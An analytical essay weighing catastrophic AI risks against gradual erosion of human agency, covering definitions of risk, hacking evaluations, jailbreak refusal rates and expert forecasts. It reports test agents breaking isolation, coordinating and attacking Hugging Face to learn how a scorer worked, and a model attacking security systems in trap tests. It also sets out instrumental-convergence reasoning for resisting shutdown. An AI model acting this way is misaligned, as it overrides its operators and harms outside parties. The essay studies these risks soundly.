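# Are the main risks of AI catastrophes, or gradual changes in human experience and agency?

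## The disagreement and the terms it uses

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which kind deserves the most worry. Supporters of the catastrophe-first view hold that the gravest risks, and the ones to work on first, are events that could kill or permanently disempower very many people or everyone. Supporters of the reconfiguration-first view say the same of slow changes in perception, habit and agency that come from everyday use of AI. (Agency here means the capacity to form aims, choose among real options and act on the choice.) The two camps often mean different things by "risk" and "existential", so clarifying these terms resolves part of the disagreement, though much of it remains.

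Two imagined cases show what each camp has in mind.

In one catastrophe scenario, hackers use AI to break into the control systems of power grids and black out much of a country. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a hypothetical attack in 2030 in which banks cannot pay out money, flights are grounded and hospitals run down their backup power. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote for the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimated in July 2026 that a grid attack costing $100 billion would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is some ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

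Security officials are prominent among those who fear this case. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), reporters asked seven former senior officials and security experts what worried them most, and several named utilities, because they think AI makes an old kind of attack easier. Hackers once had to obtain a specialised controller, or study its manuals, before they could attack it. Experts interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) think AI now cuts the time and expertise this takes. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key part in attacks on American water systems. The damage was small. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

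In the other case, the change is gradual and involves no breakdown or attack. Over twenty years, the people of a country let AI assistants choose the news they read, then the words of their letters, then their plans for the week and eventually for a career. Each step saves time, and people like it. By the end, few could say what they would have read, written or chosen unaided, and young people have never tried to do these things without AI. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits fears this sort of future because, as he argues in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, people who make fewer judgements get worse at making them.

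A person can fear both catastrophes and gradual changes in human experience and agency, so the dispute is over which are the main risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists both attacks on infrastructure and human "enfeeblement".

### The systems in question

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. An assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, and offers as a product people can talk to. ChatGPT is the best known. A model becomes an agent when the developer gives it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and lets it take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given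 time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is no longer one in 2026.

The blackout case depends on frontier models and agents, since a weak model would help a hacker little. Some catastrophes would become possible only with stronger models than today's. The twenty-year case needs only assistants like those already on sale, so the slow changes could proceed even if AI stopped improving now.

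### What "risk" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) distinguishes several technical uses of the word, four of which recur in arguments about AI.

"Risk" can mean an unwanted event that may occur, such as a blackout, the cause of such an event, such as badly secured controllers, or the probability of the event. In the last sense, the crowd of forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative in the first half of 2026 put the risk of a disruptive, state-run, AI-enabled attack on the infrastructure of a G20 country at 4%. No such attack happened before the question closed, but that was so likely anyway that it cannot show whether 4% was the right figure.

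Finally, a risk can be an expected value, which combines how likely the event is with how bad it would be:

expected loss = probability × magnitude

Expected loss is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. In an example from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out that the four meanings do not exclude one another, and writers shift between them.

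Arguments about AI risk go wrong when they confuse probability, magnitude and expected loss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". That may be right about probability, but it does not answer someone who means expected loss, which can be large even for a very unlikely event if its magnitude is large enough. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat an argument that extinction would be the worst possible outcome as evidence that it is likely.

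The formula also lets us compare a rare large loss with a common small one. Suppose, for illustration, that van der Merwe's $100 billion blackout had a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, or about $3 per person in the United States. A slow change that was certain to cost every American $3 a year would then count as equally serious. Many people find this absurd, for at least two respectable reasons.

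Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the severity of a harm. Analysts often count deaths or dollars, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a different measure of severity gives a different risk. The damage from a blackout can be stated in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for a population's ability to make up its own mind. An analyst who leaves a loss of that ability out of the total in effect counts it as zero.

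The other is the probability. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. Almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and the uncertainty is greater for technologies without precedent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this kind of ignorance should not reassure us, because an analysis that finds a tiny risk might itself be mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis has a crucial flaw, in which case the disaster would have a 1% chance. The possible flaw alone adds one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Bostrom is writing about extinction, but the reasoning applies equally to anyone who feels sure that twenty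 years of using AI assistants would leave people's judgement intact.

### Catastrophic and existential risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of choice. Grey and Segerie set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population and reserve the word "catastrophic" for disasters humanity could recover from, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Even van der Merwe's blackout would not meet that threshold, since 100 million people are a little over 1% of humanity.

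Existential risk has a stricter definition. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently destroy most of the worthwhile future open to that life. His definition comes from grading risks by scope and severity, as well as probability, and existential risks rank highest in both scope and severity. Scope runs from one person through a region and the whole globe up to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life.

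Extinction is only one of the four outcomes he then lists. Humanity might survive but never reach the level of technology it could have reached (permanent stagnation). It might reach that level in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could come through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

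Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the AI debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Because the debate is mostly about extinction, they suggest a narrower definition that restricts "existential risk" primarily to extinction. This would be tidier, but it would exclude cases that people want to include. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level for good. The narrower definition would also settle part of the present dispute by definition alone. If only extinction counts, no change in how people live can be an existential risk, however deep or lasting. On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, such a change could be one, but someone would have to argue that it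 is.

### The other meaning of "existential"

In an older philosophical use, "existential" concerns what it is to live a human life. Søren Kierkegaard, Martin Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir wrote about existence as experienced by a person who knows that she will die, cares about things and other people, and has to make sense of her situation without a guarantee that it has any meaning. A question can be existential in this sense even when nobody's survival is in doubt.

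Eisikovits uses this meaning when he calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Writers who worry that safe and comfortable people could lose their sense of purpose use it too. Grey and Segerie call this loss an "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, and describe a world in which AI outdoes humans at every activity that once gave their lives meaning.

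Few writers have connected the two meanings. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes scholars of existential risk for never discussing what "existential" means and for treating it as a synonym for the whole of human existence in crisis. This criticism is now a little too sweeping, because Greaves concedes in a footnote that the broad definition covers many cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything, and she has some sympathy with people who would prefer another term.

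A headline that calls AI an existential threat can therefore mean that AI threatens people's survival or that it threatens the way they live, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A study showing that students who rely on an AI assistant think less for themselves would be evidence about how people live, but connecting it to their survival would take much more argument. A proof that no AI system could ever seize power would not weaken the twenty-year case.

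### Speed, severity and permanence

A harm from AI can be sudden or slow, severe or mild, and permanent or reversible, in any combination. People arguing about AI often assume that sudden harms are also severe and permanent, and that slow harms are also mild and reversible.

A harm's speed, severity and permanence can vary separately. A week-long blackout is sudden and severe, but reversible for the survivors. Forgetting how to read a map because a phone gives directions is slow and mild, and an afternoon's practice may undo it. Extreme climate change, an example Greaves gives from outside AI, is slow and severe, and it might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing human extinction any closer.

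Some of the literature supports treating suddenness and severity as the same thing. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as understanding a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which makes suddenness part of the definition. But Ord's list of outcomes describes where humanity ends up, and an inescapable dystopia is just as bad if it took eighty years to arrive. Kasirzadeh and, separately, Jan Kulveit and colleagues in their work on "gradual disempowerment" argue that slow changes could end in existential catastrophe.

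Permanence is the hardest of the three to establish. Greaves imagines an observer speaking just after a worldwide dictatorship has taken power with the help of AI. The dictatorship looks permanent, but the observer cannot know that it is, because it might fall after ten years. The same problem arises for the population in the second opening case. If hardly anyone in the twentieth year can follow a long argument without help, no one could tell from conditions that year whether the loss is lasting or whether a generation of schooling could repair it. People who rank slow changes low tend to assume that they are reversible, and people who rank them high tend to assume the opposite, but either assumption needs its own evidence.

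### Present harms are a separate matter

A third set of worries, about the harm AI systems already do, often gets confused with worries about gradual change because both are contrasted with extinction. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination, misinformation, surveillance, leaks of personal data and the displacement of workers among what researchers call "social" or "ethical" risks. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than a thousand incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did.

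A bank's software might turn down loan applicants because of prejudice in the data behind it. Each of these rejections has a victim and a date, and the system has malfunctioned by any reasonable standard. The applicant can appeal, a court can award damages, and the bank can fix the software while continuing to use it.

The twenty-year case has none of these features. The assistants may be accurate and fair. Nobody has a complaint, no single decision did the harm, and fixing the software would not help, because the better it works, the more people hand over to it. A database of incidents would not record the change, since no incident occurs. Eisikovits makes the same distinction. He regards biased loan and hiring decisions as big problems that policymakers should address, but separates them from the concern he goes on to discuss.

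Present harms and gradual changes can overlap. AI-generated false news does immediate harm to the people it deceives, and if it continues for long enough, it may change what a whole public is prepared to believe. But a person can put today's victims first and care very little about gradual change, as many critics of the extinction debate do.

### From the 2023 statement to 2026

The public argument took its present form on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had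 not signed. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported a preamble in which they wrote that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted to overcome this obstacle.

The press release also called it crucial to deal with harms people were already suffering. This did not satisfy the critics, whose replies Swoboda and colleagues collect. An editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, saw such talk as a diversion by the same people who were investing in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted attention on current problems. Hinton said that his concerns were different from Gebru's and that hers were not "existentially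 serious", as Kasirzadeh recounts.

Almost all of these replies contrasted extinction with present harms. Eisikovits's reply was unusual in contrasting it with slow change, so the reconfiguration-first view has been discussed less in public than the attention to the statement would suggest.

By 2026 part of the debate had moved from thought experiments to particular attacks. Eisikovits had argued in 2023 that existing AI could not do damage on the scale of pandemics or nuclear weapons, partly because it lacked autonomous access to critical infrastructure. The attacks that Sabin describes weaken this argument but don't refute it, because people ran them and used AI as a tool. Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck that prevents attackers from causing a very large blackout; the main constraint seems to be the attackers' operational ability. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads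 the AI company Elicit, thinks it plausible that AI-powered attacks will target power, banking or water within a year, and advises households to prepare for two weeks of disruption. However, Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports that there is no evidence of an imminent attack that could disable such services together.

Meanwhile, some researchers had stopped treating gradual change and catastrophe as competing concerns. Grey and Segerie class the erosion of human agency as a "systemic" risk, a category they list alongside misuse by people and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They think risks in all three categories could become catastrophic. As of 2026, there are therefore at least four positions. Some people put takeovers and mass-casualty attacks first, some put the people AI already harms first, some put changes in how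 people live first, and some think those changes matter mainly because they may lead to disaster.

### Four questions inside "mainly"

To ask whether the main risks of AI are catastrophes or gradual changes is to ask several things at once.

Some gradual change is close to certain, because any tool that people use daily alters what they practise. The likelihood of catastrophe is harder to estimate. Bostrom reported that experts typically put the total existential risk from all causes at 10 to 20% for this century, and added that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. The comparison is only fair between outcomes of similar severity, since a minor change, such as some people writing worse letters, is bound to be more likely than everyone dying. The likelihood that people will suffer a lasting loss of the ability to govern themselves is much less certain.

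*Which is worse?* To most people the obvious answer is extinction, but how much worse it is depends on what one thinks about people who do not exist yet. If the value of the future is the sum of all the good lives in it, premature extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves notes that this is less clear on views that count only what is good or bad for particular people. She also argues that even a person unmoved by extinction is likely to regard an inescapable dystopia as a catastrophe.

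*Which comes first?* By date, gradual change has the better claim, since it is already possible with existing assistants, while a takeover would need far more capable systems. But a harm can become visible long after the last chance to prevent it, and a government deciding when to act needs to know when that last chance is. One risk can also come first in the sense that it affects the other. People who have lost the habit of judging for themselves might be worse at averting a disaster, and a disaster that killed everyone would end any chance of recovering that habit.

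A funder or a minister has to decide which risk deserves the next unit of effort, and they can't decide that from the size of the risks alone. They also need to know how much of the expected loss the next million dollars would remove. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of 1,000 and the money would cut it by 0.1%, while another has an expected loss of 100 and the same money would cut it by 5%. The money would prevent a loss of 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it should go to the smaller risk, at least until the cheap measures against that risk run out.

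A person can consistently answer "catastrophe" to one of these questions and "gradual change" to another. For example, someone might agree with the catastrophe-first view that extinction would be far worse, but side with its opponents on where to spend the next dollar because they see no useful way to spend it on preventing extinction.

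## The argument for putting catastrophe first

Most versions of the catastrophe-first case rest on four premises:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities that could cause harm on a mass scale.
2. People could misuse those abilities, or lose control of the systems that have them.
3. Present safeguards do not reliably prevent either.
4. The loss would be so large and so hard to undo that even a small chance of it outweighs harms that are milder but surer.

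The premises about ability, misuse and safeguards are meant to show that the chance of disaster is more than negligible. The last premise concerns how heavily that chance should weigh. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating evidence for one step of such an argument as evidence for all of it. For a dangerous act by an AI system to end humanity, the damage would have to spread, and attempts to stop it and recover from it would have to fail. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

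### What AI systems can do

The best public evidence that AI models have dangerous abilities comes from tests of hacking, because testers can measure it without hurting anybody. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for AI models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

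Mythos Preview at first failed to finish Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes the kind of industrial control equipment that runs power stations and waterworks. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

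The institute also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost a sixfold increase per year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them.

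A much harder test followed in December, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months on the test network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

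Some test conditions made the attack easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, no security staff were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a stage of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do, because they could do better with bigger budgets or a human steering them.

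OpenAI had reached a similar judgement three months earlier. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user account to full control. Success against one browser and one operating system is weak evidence that Astra meets the first criterion, which requires "many" systems. The Zero Energy result fits the second criterion better, although that target was a simulation.

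A skilled hacker would have to attack infrastructure to cause mass harm, and these ranges test the operational skill that van der Merwe saw as the main constraint on causing a very large blackout. The tests therefore support the first premise for severe disruption. They support it much less for extinction, because a blackout, however long, would leave most people alive.

Pandemics are a more likely route to deaths in the hundreds of millions, but the evidence there is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. But these were designs on a computer, and someone would still have had to make them. Similarly, a language model may give excellent answers about viruses without enabling its user to do anything in a laboratory.

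Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The primary endpoint was completing the core workflow, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The difference was not statistically significant.

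This is evidence against the claim that a chatbot turns an amateur into a bioweapons maker, but it offers limited reassurance. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from the middle of 2025 and did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are better placed to cause great harm. For now, the first premise is much better supported in computing than in biology.

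### Misuse and loss of control

Some people will clearly misuse a powerful tool. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. According to Engadget, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. None of these attacks came near a catastrophe, but they show that hostile people are already using AI against governments.

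Loss of control is harder to argue for, and supporters rely on two theses associated with Bostrom. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at finding means to an end. For example, making a chess program stronger makes it better at winning but doesn't change its goal. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a system will become benevolent just because it becomes more intelligent. Melanie Mitchell disagrees, saying in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

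Orthogonality implies only that bad goals are possible. Supporters argue that they are also likely, because it is hard to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Similarly, a developer who trains a system to score well on some measure may get one that scores very well without serving the measure's purpose.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for nearly any final goal, so very different systems would tend to pursue them. Suppose a company gives an agent the single goal of settling as many customer complaints as possible. The agent can't settle complaints while it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown serves the goal. Getting more money and computing power also serves it, as does preventing anyone from changing the goal, because a later version with another goal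 would settle fewer complaints. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or make shoes, and it doesn't assume that the agent hates people or is conscious.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this reasoning is conditional. Whether continued operation or extra resources help a system depends on its objective and constraints. An agent booking one flight gains nothing from a second data centre. The thesis is strongest for systems with open-ended goals, long horizons and considerable freedom, which are roughly the systems companies are trying to sell.

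In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, but the claim that such a system could keep a foolish or monstrous goal treats intelligence as mere skill at achieving goals. On their view, a system intelligent enough to take over would be intelligent enough to wonder whether it should. But understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it. A con man may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Müller and Cannon do show that defenders of the argument must establish that the same separation is possible in machines, and that a definition of intelligence isn't enough to establish it.

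### What happened in July 2026

All of this was theory until July 2026. That month, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It seemed to METR that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

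OpenAI later turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack makes sense only as a means to something else. The attack is also the clearest case so far of AI agents coordinating against a real organisation that was not part of their task.

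But the agents were in a test that instructed them to build attacks, a very different situation from an office assistant committing crimes unprompted. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to survive or to gain lasting power over anyone. They also ran without the protections OpenAI puts on its public products, which the company believes would have prevented the incident. The incident supports the claim that capable agents can pursue a goal by means their operators never intended, but it killed no one and does not show how such behaviour would scale to a disaster.

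AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports another case, in which agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task. The paper describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

These events allow a test of a sceptical paper from the year before, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025. El Louadi examined the classic argument in which an AI system improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. He concluded that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resists correction, all of which the argument requires.

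The incidents weaken his claim about strategy the most. He said current models lacked the properties that would make catastrophe plausible, and he took their flattery of users as a sign that they defer too much to people. That description does not fit well with hundreds of agents pooling information to break into an outside company. His claim about misalignment holds up better. The July agents were misaligned in that they did things their operators did not want, but the result was not lethal, and Astra's clean record on the follow-up test suggests that training can reduce the problem. The incidents are not evidence about self-improvement, because no system in them redesigned itself.

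Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak to begin with. He argues that progress is slowing because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But an exam has a maximum score, so gains must shrink as models approach it. He also infers from smooth statistical trends that no sudden change is coming. But the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next.

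He is right that decades without an intelligence explosion should lower our confidence in the idea. How far it should fall depends on whether we should have expected one by now. If self-improvement takes off only above some level of ability, its absence below that level is very weak evidence against an explosion.

### Would people be able to step in?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, but still think it very unlikely to exterminate us. They point out that intelligence has not determined which species died out in the past. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of which were more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its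 environment, and Richards and colleagues conclude that AI is in no position to do any of these.

Their argument rests mostly on AI's dependence on people to run the physical economy. People mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and lay the cables, and without them AI systems could not keep running. They argue that a superintelligence would see this and want to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would change that. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could stop at every step towards automation.

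This objection makes a very strong point that a takeover needs a supply chain, which many takeover stories leave out. But it only concerns an AI system acting by itself, and the essay concedes that massive death from the misuse of AI is a real possibility. The objection also explains why a system might keep people alive, but it doesn't show that the system would leave them in charge. A permanently subjugated humanity that mines metal for its ruler would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

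Swoboda and colleagues reply that the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are the least useful. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument assumes a lot, because they define superintelligence as greatly surpassing humans at nearly everything, which lets them credit it with any ability the scenario requires. Their point about earlier checkpoints is more persuasive, because it concerns how people behave. To stop in time, developers would have to recognise that the next model is the dangerous one and then agree not to build it, and competition gives each of them a reason to play down the danger. When a public letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

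The events of 2026 support both sides in part. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain large training runs for longer. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. Both organisations intervened even though it disrupted their own work, but they did so only afterwards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Intervening afterwards works for harms that people can survive and learn from, but it would be no use if people could not recover from the first failure.

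### How good the safeguards are

Safeguards have to work against both people who get a model to help with an attack and models that act outside their instructions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that look for abuse, and monitors the models' reasoning and actions so it can halt a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections before launching Astra on 3 September.

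They have improved. On OpenAI's set of "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden help with hacking and Astra refused 91.5%. That still leaves 8.5%. If an attacker could simply try again and each attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers may catch a persistent attacker or close the account. The sum nevertheless shows why a refusal rate that would be excellent in most products is uncomfortable here, where one success may be enough.

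The zero on the trap test calls for similar caution. OpenAI designed the test and modelled it on an incident it already knew about. The result shows that Astra does not repeat that misbehaviour under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in situations no one has thought of.

Another criticism is that human carelessness, greed and bad judgement make AI dangerous, so ordinary good practice should fix the problem without any special study of takeovers. The incident at AISI partly supports this, since the testers themselves had given the agents internet access because they wanted to copy the tools a real attacker would have. Swoboda and colleagues answer that finding out which human failings matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. Good practice also has a practical limit, because safeguards work only on the copies of a model that have them. AISI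 expects that abilities now under tight control may spread over time.

The third premise is therefore true in its modest form. Current safeguards reduce the danger but do not reliably remove it, and the companies that build them hardly claim otherwise. Whether safeguards will catch up or fall further behind is a separate question, but the trend in refusal rates is mildly encouraging.

### How likely experts think it is

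*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) is the largest survey. In late 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a wider one that includes it, so the result suggests that many respondents were choosing a small round number.

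Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues used a more demanding method in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Over several months in 2022, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet.

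A third method is to split the outcome into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of advanced, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
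| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power for good | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The method's advantage is that a critic can say which step she rejects. Its weakness is that modest changes compound, so halving just two of the six probabilities lowers the result to 1.3%.

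These numbers are not directly comparable, because only some include disempowerment as well as extinction, and only some have a deadline. They also predate the tests and incidents of 2026. Informed people have given estimates from well under 1% to above 10%, and none of the methods can show who is right.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies where such people's views diverge, using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but disagree about how fast abilities will grow and whether mistakes will be recoverable. One podcast is a narrow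 sample, but the finding is somewhat hopeful, because evidence can in principle settle such disputes.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are much more skeptical of the numbers. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that probability calculations were very common. One paper suggested that a particular AI design could reduce the risk to about 0.05%; another proposed 5% as the highest acceptable risk. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look objective and give authority to whoever produces them.

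Their more damaging complaint is that almost none of the papers discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. Most treated its progress as something that simply happens. The philosopher David Thorstad was a rare exception, pointing to physical limits on shrinking transistors and to falling returns on research. A forecast that leaves out the supply of chips is a poor one, and Carlsmith's table has the same flaw wherever such assumptions are left unstated in its first line.

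The review is limited to journal literature that Bareis and colleagues found in a September 2024 database search, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Material conditions can also shift the estimate either way, since a chip shortage would delay dangerous systems and a surge in investment would speed their arrival. The criticism applies to predictions, not to a test in which an existing model breaks into a network.

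### Weighing a small chance of an enormous loss

The arithmetic behind the fourth premise is simple. There are about 8 billion people, and a 1% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths

which is roughly the toll of the Second World War. At the superforecasters' 0.38% the expected loss is about 30 million deaths, and at the AI specialists' 3% it is 240 million. Very few other dangers come close.

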